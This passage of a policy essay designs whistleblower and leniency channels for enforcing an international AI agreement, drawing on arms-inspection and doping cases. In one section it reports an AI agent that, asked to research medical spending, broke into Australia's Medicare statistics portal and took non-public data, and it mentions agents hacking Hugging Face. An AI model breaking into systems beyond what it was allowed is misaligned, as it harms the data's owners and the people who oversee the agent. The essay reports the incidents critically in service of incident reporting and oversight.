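WADA's lawyer thought Pishchalnikova's account was precise, and nobody followed it up. Believing a false account can do far more damage. An Iraqi asylum seeker in Germany, code-named Curveball, described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. The United States presented his story to the UN Security Council in February 2003 as part of its case for war. The UN inspectors found no such laboratories, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003* (2003). Curveball admitted in 2011 that he had invented them.

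Offering asylum and money attracts fabricators like Curveball, and X could also send somebody with a false story to embarrass the body or learn how it works. The checks have to catch both without revealing what the body is asking about. The body could compare the chip serial numbers the engineer provides with the manufacturer's sales records, which X does not control, and hide them in a larger batch of routine queries. Satellite images could confirm the building and its cooling equipment. The engineer could also predict something an outsider could not know, such as a maintenance shutdown of the cluster next Tuesday, and a satellite could look for the drop in heat.

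She should not have to smuggle out a hard drive. But if she already has a record that would let inspectors detect later tampering, it may be very valuable. WADA's investigators obtained a copy of the Moscow laboratory's database from a whistleblower in 2017. When WADA readmitted RUSADA the following year, it required Russia to hand over the authentic data. The version Moscow supplied in January 2019 did not match the whistleblower's copy. Somebody had deleted evidence of doping and planted messages that made Rodchenkov look like an extortionist.

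In December 2019 WADA banned Russia from major events for four years for tampering, according to The Moscow Times' *‘We Got What We Deserved’* (2019). The Court of Arbitration for Sport later halved the ban. The engineer could do something similar with a list of serial numbers or the hash of a log file, which fits on a scrap of paper.

### Get the filer to safety

The most important revelations about the Soviet biological weapons programme came from people who left the country. The Soviet Union had joined the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, but the treaty has no inspectorate. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed an institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain during a trip to France in October 1989. He described Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian laboratories that was secretly developing weapons, including antibiotic-resistant plague.

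Britain and the United States kept his account secret and raised it privately with Mikhail Gorbachev's government in 1990. Their experts did not visit the sites until January 1991, 15 months after he left. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who helped prepare for the visit, defected to the United States in 1992. He later described how his colleagues cleaned up laboratories and stalled the visitors with long drives and banquets.

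Moscow knew Pasechnik was missing as soon as he failed to return, so secrecy could protect his information only briefly. Like anyone who leaves relatives behind, he also had reason to worry about them. An AI body should move a filer and her close family together and have the inspection ready before they leave.

The UN tried to arrange safe interviews for Iraqi weapons scientists in 2002. Resolution 1441, reprinted in the United Nations' *Security Council Holds Iraq in ‘Material Breach’ of Disarmament Obligations* (2002), let inspectors interview anyone in private, inside or outside Iraq. Inspectors could also arrange travel for interviewees' families and decide on their own to exclude Iraqi officials from the interviews.

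By late January 2003, UN weapons inspectors had asked 11 people for private interviews in Baghdad. All 11 had insisted on having an Iraqi official present or on meeting at the offices of Iraq's monitoring directorate. Hans Blix, the chief inspector, suggested in *An Update on Inspection* (2003) that they might want proof that they had said nothing the authorities would dislike. By 7 March, ten of the 38 people asked had accepted his terms, seven of them in the previous week. Iraq seemed to have begun encouraging scientists to speak alone, but Blix still doubted that anyone could be free of pressure inside the country, according to the UK's Iraq Inquiry. When the inspectors left on 18 March, they had held 14 of the 54 private interviews they had requested.

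These scientists' willingness to be interviewed privately changed with their government's attitude, so the right to a private interview did little by itself. Accepting one drew attention to the scientist. The Aspen engineer would face the same problem under Article IX of the MIRI draft, which lets a researcher's home state oversee interviews to prevent misconduct. The agreement should make private interviews compulsory for everyone on a monitored project, so nobody has to explain why she agreed to one.

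Interviews abroad made no progress, and on 7 March Blix still only intended to request them. The resolution did not explain how to bring scientists out or who would give them asylum, and Cyprus agreed to host the interviews but refused asylum, according to TIME's *UN Moves to Take Iraqi Scientists Abroad*. Britain and the United States had offered to take people in. Blix said his inspectors would not abduct anyone and were "not serving as a defection agency".

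The scientists also knew about Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run Iraq's weapons programmes and fled to Jordan in August 1995. Iraq then handed over a large archive and admitted that it had loaded biological agents into weapons. Kamel went home in February 1996 after he was promised a pardon, and gunmen killed him within days.

Article X goes further than Resolution 1441 by requiring states to offer asylum or humanitarian protection, provide travel documents and coordinate safe transit. It doesn't specify which state would take a particular person. Several countries should commit in advance to taking a number of people, so that an official can tell the engineer where she would live. Scher and colleagues mention American precedents: a 1949 law admitting up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offering up to 750 visas to scientists from the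 former Soviet Union.

The draft also suggests the 1951 Refugee Convention as a framework, perhaps with an amendment to cover AI whistleblowers. But the convention excludes anyone seriously suspected of a crime against humanity. If states extended that crime to superintelligence research, as a footnote in the draft suggests, an engineer could lose her claim to refugee status by confessing to it. Countries that ban returning people to torture would still have to let her stay, but perhaps without the right to work or bring her family. The agreement should create its own protected status for filers.

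X could refuse to let her leave, or confiscate the passports of everyone on the project if it expects defections. The agreement could require monitored laboratories to regularly send staff and their families abroad for technical meetings, and treat a refusal as grounds for an inspection. A small, secret project would not declare its staff, so some filers would still have to stay in the country. In their cases, the body should look for a second source, such as satellite images or a supplier's records, that could justify an inspection without their report.

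### Inspect before X can clear the site

Once the engineer is safe, X will probably learn of her absence within days. Under the MIRI drafts, council members would learn the location before the inspectors set off, because they have to approve the visit. If X sat on the council, it could start looking for the informant during the debate. It would then have another 24 hours after approval before it had to open the site.

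The inspectors in Iraq had a better rule. Iraq learned of a new site only when the inspectors arrived and handed over the notification. The inspectors could also order Iraq to stop all movement in a zone around the site, so that nobody could carry anything away. Under a similar rule for AI, the council could approve a visit to X in general terms, on the panel's advice, and keep the address sealed until the team arrived.

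Few states would accept what the Security Council imposed on a country under threat of war. Even if X keeps its 24 hours, the inspectors could arrive first under cover of a routine visit and surround the site as soon as the 24 hours begin. Officials could then search anyone leaving, as the drafts already allow, but they could not stop an administrator inside from deleting logs. This is another reason to collect the engineer's hashes beforehand.

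When the inspectors arrive, X should receive formal notice that describes the suspected breach and contains nothing that identifies the filer. After the hold ends, the body can tell its other members. Aspen or its government can challenge the evidence before the panel, which should rely on what inspectors found and call the engineer only if her testimony is essential. If the body cannot confirm her report within 90 days, it should close the file without telling X. X will not get to answer the accusation, but the accusation will have had no consequences.

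### When X prosecutes the filer for revealing secrets

Article X voids non-disclosure agreements that employers use against whistleblowers and requires states to prevent retaliation, including criminal action. But the violating state's prosecutors would say they were punishing the leak of a state secret, not the report of a violation, and a national court might well agree.

In 1992 Vil Mirzayanov, a chemist who had worked on Russia's chemical weapons, helped to reveal in a newspaper that the country was developing a new type of nerve agent while negotiating a treaty to ban such weapons. The authorities arrested him for disclosing state secrets, tried him behind closed doors and dropped the case in 1994 after protests from scientists abroad. A Moscow court also ordered Rodchenkov's arrest in 2017, on charges of abusing his position.

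Democracies have secrecy laws too. American law protects intelligence staff who complain to an inspector general or to Congress in the approved way, but it does not let them send classified evidence to an international organisation. An engineer on a secret American project could therefore face prosecution for using the Article X channel.

Each state should therefore change its secrecy law when it joins, so that it is no longer a crime to send the body a limited set of facts about a violation: the location, dates, chips, people involved and approximate size of the training run. Model weights, weapon designs and the names of intelligence agents would stay secret, and a filer who published them would get no protection. States may find this easier to accept than a general right to disclose, and a short list of permitted facts makes filers less likely to break the law by accident.

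If state X is already cheating, changing the law will not restrain it. A promise from the other members has practical value, and they should refuse to extradite a filer or act on X's international arrest notices. They could also treat a filer's arrest as grounds for inspecting the laboratory where she worked.

### Sealed filings

Some people will write a confession long before they are ready for anyone to read it. The engineer may be waiting for her daughter to finish school, or for a trip abroad. She could encrypt her confession and place it in escrow, with custodians who may open it only on agreed conditions. Three custodians in different countries could each hold part of the key, so that any two of them can open it. They would do so when she told them she was safe, or if she missed a monthly message, which might mean that X had arrested her.

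Another condition could be that a second person files about the same cluster. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed escrows of this type in 2012 for complaints such as sexual harassment, where people are reluctant to be the first to accuse someone powerful. In a state programme, two reports would support each other and make it harder for X to blame the leak on one engineer.

Waiting for a second report also loses some warnings. Suppose 12 people know about the cluster and each has a 10% chance of reporting within a year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports is 72%, but the chance that at least two do is only 34%. The escrow would have to double each person's chance of reporting, to 20%, to raise the second figure to 73% and match an ordinary channel that acts on one report. The filer should choose whether to wait, and the body should urge her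 not to if the training run could be dangerous.

An entry in the shared log normally counts abroad only if its full text reaches the international body within an hour, but an individual in a state that is directing the violation should get a limited exception. Her sealed filing could hold her place in the queue for 90 days, and she could renew it by explaining why she was still in danger. If inspectors asked about the cluster before she opened the filing, she would get a reduced penalty instead of immunity. The executives who ordered the run could not file under seal, because they would treat it as free insurance against getting caught.

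While the filing stays sealed, the person who filed it will probably have to keep working on the project, because refusing would attract attention. She should keep her immunity as long as she does nothing beyond her normal duties.

### Filers who want to escape an honest regulator

Larch works in a country whose regulator had nothing to do with its breach. Larch's director could still claim that the government had ordered the secret run. The body would then delay notifying the regulator for up to 90 days, and he could use the time to move money abroad, delete emails and apply for asylum.

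A hold should therefore delay only notice. The time limit for prosecution should pause during the hold so that the regulator doesn't lose a case because of the delay. Larch would still have to meet its 72-hour deadline for copying logs and leave its money and records where they are. The agreement should also require closer scrutiny of a laboratory's request for a longer hold than of an engineer's, because the company can usually protect its staff by moving them and has more to gain from delay.

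If the director knowingly lied about state involvement, he should lose his immunity and his claim to protection. He should keep both if he made an honest mistake, since people inside a company can find it hard to tell a ministry's hint from an order. Leniency would cover only the breach of the AI agreement. If he had also embezzled Larch's money, he could still face trial for that, and no member state should give him asylum to help him avoid it.

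The director might file only after hearing that the regulator was already investigating Larch. Regulators could guard against this by entering a sealed note of each new investigation in the shared log. If the body later received a filing about the same chips, it could ask the regulator to open that one note, but only after the filer was out of danger. A note that predated the filing would end the extended hold and reduce what the director could earn. X could abuse this by logging an investigation of every laboratory it controls, so the panel should ignore any note that the regulator cannot back with evidence of real work, such as interviews it had already held or records it had seized.

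## Choose which existing authorities could start a shared queue

No international body exists to receive the engineer's filing, so the first shared queue would have to run on existing authorities. None appears to offer immunity to the first person who confesses to breaking AI rules, though several can already punish some of what an AI agreement would forbid.

### What each authority can punish at the end of 2026

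| Authority | Breaches it can punish | Maximum penalty | Reporting channel | Can it promise leniency today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission, through its AI Office | Failing to notify a very large model, manage its risks or report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Incident reports to the AI Office, plus an online tool for whistleblowers | Probably, by publishing a notice on how it sets fines |
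| US Commerce Department | Exporting controlled chips without a licence | Civil: about $374,000 or twice the value of the deal. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years in prison | Voluntary disclosure to its export enforcement office | Reduced civil penalties, yes; criminal charges are up to the Justice Department |
| California's attorney general | False statements about catastrophic risk, missing incident reports, breaking the developer's own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Can settle or decline to sue, but has no programme |
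| New York's attorney general, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same as California | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Same as California |
| United Kingdom | Nothing specific to frontier models | None | The AI Security Institute, by voluntary arrangement | There is no penalty to waive |
| Cyberspace Administration of China | Breaches of security, content and incident-reporting rules | 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) under the Cybersecurity Law, more under data laws | Hotline and website | Yes, a reduced penalty for admitting a breach that officials did not know about |

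The EU has the rule closest to a ban on undeclared training. Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP, which is ten times the limit in the MIRI draft. But the duty covers models meant for the EU market, so a laboratory that trained a model only for internal use could argue that it owed no notice. The Commission could probably offer leniency without new legislation. It started its cartel leniency programme in 1996 by publishing a notice, relying on its discretion over fines, and it has similar discretion over fines for general-purpose AI models.

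American export law is the only regime in the table that clearly exposes several participants to prison for the same AI-related breach. A chip dealer, a shipper and the owner of a shell company can each report the others. The Commerce Department already treats voluntary disclosure as a reason to reduce a penalty, but it does not rank the people who come forward. Since 2024 it has also treated a deliberate decision to hide a significant violation as a reason to increase a penalty. The law's reach is growing. On 16 November the department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. This restriction could cover part of the earlier example in which an employee in one country operates chips in another.

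The state laws apply to the right companies, but their penalties are small. A million-dollar fine is trivial beside the cost of training a frontier model, so immunity from it would attract few filers. Illinois has added compulsory safety audits, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Like better inspections, audits give a developer with a hidden training run a reason to report it before the auditors find it. A designer should check Illinois's penalties and its power to waive them before inviting the state to join.

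Congress is considering the FRONTIER Act, which would require risk management and outside evaluation. President Trump has also set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". Its leaders include the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, and its report is due around 1 February 2027. The director of national intelligence should not run a federal queue, because few foreign engineers would confess to a US intelligence official.

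### What the accord and the US–China dialogue commit anyone to

In the White House accord of September 2026, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI agreed to four layers of control. Each company would monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, work with an independent external auditor, and give a board committee oversight of all three. The reports go to the board, and no layer includes reporting failures to a government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method. The signatories accepted only that it "may make sense" to turn the steps into law later.

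The Federal Trade Commission might still bring a deception case against a company that falsely claimed to follow the accord, though nobody has tested this. Companies also have a reason not to share bad news with each other. Crowell & Moring report that plaintiffs have already sued AI developers over alleged coordination to "pace" development. Filing only with an authority avoids most of that risk.

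The US–China dialogue commits the two governments to little more. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the countries expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models and had agreed to set up a direct channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reported. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026)). Trump told NBC that both leaders favoured at least minimal safeguards but had not discussed definitions, according to HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*.

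None of this obliges either government to admit its own breach or to spare a laboratory that admits one from punishment. But the incident channel could become the start of a queue for states if both sides time-stamped every alert and promised not to treat a prompt alert as an admission of hostile intent.

### How Australia learned about the Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, asked to research medical spending, broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, which runs the portal, that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) used almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which a minister released in November, to reconstruct what happened next.

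| Stage of the delay | Dates (Australian time) | Days |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had not yet recorded the breach | 19 June to 12 August | 54 |
| OpenAI had recorded it but not told Australia | 12 August to 10 September | 29 |
| Services Australia had the email, but the prime minister's office did not know | 10 to 19 September | 9 |

OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 a.m. in an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and a weekend followed. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about a week before the company sent the email, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

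A confession queue could not have helped during the first 54 days, because OpenAI had not yet noticed the breach. It found the breach while reviewing training incidents, after the revelation that its agents had hacked the technology company Hugging Face.

A queue alone would also have done little about the next 29 days, because OpenAI had no punishment to escape and no rival who might file first. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current Australian law, and the federal police opened no investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. Only OpenAI's own staff could have reported the breach before the company did. The 72-hour deadline for securing evidence would not have helped, because it runs from filing. Australia needed a legal duty to report within a fixed time of discovery. California's reporting duty would probably not have applied, since its definition of a critical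 incident centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk, and its reports go to a Californian office.

A queue's reception desk would have helped with the last nine days, because officials would have answered at 2.42 a.m., issued a receipt and known whom to call in Canberra. A desk that accepts partial reports would also have suited a company still working out what had happened. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reported that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform, even with partial information". Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reported that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. One shared desk could have passed warnings to several governments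 at once.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the breach. One is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review itself creates no duty and sets no start date. The government also plans an AI safety regulator and is considering a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm by an AI model. Head Topics reports that companies reporting on time can expect some protection from penalties.

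That protection would go to every company that reports on time, whereas a queue gives the most to whoever comes first. The Australian approach is better for an accident inside one company, because there is no partner who might confess first. A queue becomes useful once people conspire to hide the accident. Suppose Larch's agents break into a foreign ministry, a director orders two engineers to delete the logs, and a cloud provider agrees to keep quiet. Each of them then has wrongdoing to confess and could be reported by the others. The same desk could take both accident reports and confessions.

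### A first version that needs no treaty

Two authorities could start the queue by signing a memorandum of understanding, which is not legally binding and so needs no ratification. The European Commission and California's attorney general would make the best first pair. The Commission can fine any developer that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, including Chinese developers. California is home to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and its attorney general can demand documents from them. Australia's regulator could join third, once it exists. The government there plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

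The US Constitution requires Congress's consent for a state to enter an agreement or compact with a foreign power, but states regularly sign non-binding arrangements with foreign governments. In 2020 a federal judge rejected the first Trump administration's challenge to a more ambitious arrangement, which linked California's carbon market with Quebec's. The second Trump administration has told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, so California should expect another lawsuit.

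The memorandum should cover only breaches that both members can already punish, such as hiding a serious incident or giving false information about a model's risks. A marker from one member would also hold a company's place with the other. The Commission would publish this promise in a notice on fines, and the attorney general would publish it in an enforcement policy, so that companies' lawyers could rely on it.

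With no international body to run the shared log, each authority would keep its own log and send digests of it to the other. The filer's waiver and the limits on using a filer's evidence would stay the same as in the international design. California exempts reports of critical incidents from public-records requests, and the attorney general should confirm that markers get equivalent protection before the queue opens. A member could leave with six months' notice, but existing filers would keep their places.

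A year without filings would not mean this arrangement had failed. State penalties are small and neither regime fines engineers, so few people would need forgiveness. The pilot would test whether someone at the desk answers at night, whether the two logs match, and whether officials in Brussels and Sacramento judge overlap between filings the same way. Willing laboratories could submit invented confessions for these tests.

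A memorandum on smuggled chips would be a better test of whether people race to confess, because several people take part in such schemes and some risk prison. The US Commerce Department could sign it with Singapore, where prosecutors charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips, and with Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips are made. The Trump administration might also find it easier to support, since it would strengthen export controls that are already being tightened. But China would see the queue as a tool of American export policy, so it would be a poor foundation for a body that China is later supposed to trust. The two pilots should therefore stay separate.

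### How many members a queue needs

When BIAC proposed the one-stop marker for cartels, it expected the system to start with a small group and let others opt in. It considered the American and European authorities indispensable and thought the system would also need several others, perhaps drawn from the founders of the International Competition Network. That network began in 2001 with 14 members and now has more than 130. Its growth supports starting small, but its founders already included the United States and the EU.

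BIAC offered no test of its claim. The reasoning behind it is sound, though, because a filer gains little from immunity in a few places if the authorities it fears most can still punish it. The imaginary cement maker Alder gives a rough measure. Suppose member authorities control a share *m* of its 100 million fine, and non-members learn of any confession with probability *ℓ*, whoever makes it. Confessing then costs Alder 100(1 − *m*)*ℓ* million. If a partner confesses first, Alder loses the members' share as well. Keeping the other figures from that example, Alder does better to confess once its suspicion of its partners passes

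(30 + 100(1 − *m*)*ℓ*) / (30 + 100*m* + 100(1 − *m*)*ℓ*)

| Share of the fine that members control | Non-members always learn of the confession | Non-members learn one time in four |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23% | 23% |
| 80% | 38% | 30% |
| 50% | 62% | 46% |
| 20% | 85% | 71% |

A queue whose members control four-fifths of the punishment works nearly as well as a complete one, especially if they keep its information secret from outsiders. If they control only one-fifth, only a participant who is almost sure of being betrayed will file. The members that matter are therefore those that can punish a particular filer, and they differ from one filer to the next. For an American laboratory, they are the federal government, its home state and the EU. For a laboratory in Shenzhen, the Chinese government matters far more than any other authority.

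An AI agreement that limits training would need both the United States and China, because they have most of the laboratories able to break it. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea should come next. Their companies make most of the world's advanced AI chips, the machines that print them and much of the memory they use, so their records could confirm a confession about hidden hardware. Technical staff from the UK's AI Security Institute could check filings, but the UK has no penalty to waive until Parliament creates one.

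Without China, the queue could still reach people and firms on the foreign side of a Chinese breach, such as a dealer in Singapore, a data-centre owner in Malaysia, a remote employee or the developer's European subsidiary. It could offer an engineer inside China little beyond a secret channel and a way to leave the country. American officials would also hesitate to expose their laboratories to a system that did not apply to their main rival. China's absence would be easier to accept in a pilot that enforces existing domestic laws, because members would not give up anything they could otherwise use against China.

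Without the US federal government, the EU could still fine American laboratories over models they sell in Europe, and it can threaten much larger fines than California can. But the training logs are mostly in the United States, where European officials cannot search for them. If California took part, its attorney general could demand the records. Larch could then win leniency on its European fine and its state penalty, but the Justice Department could still charge it over smuggled chips or computer intrusion. Larch's lawyers should ask federal prosecutors for a written assurance before filing, and a careful board may refuse to file without one.
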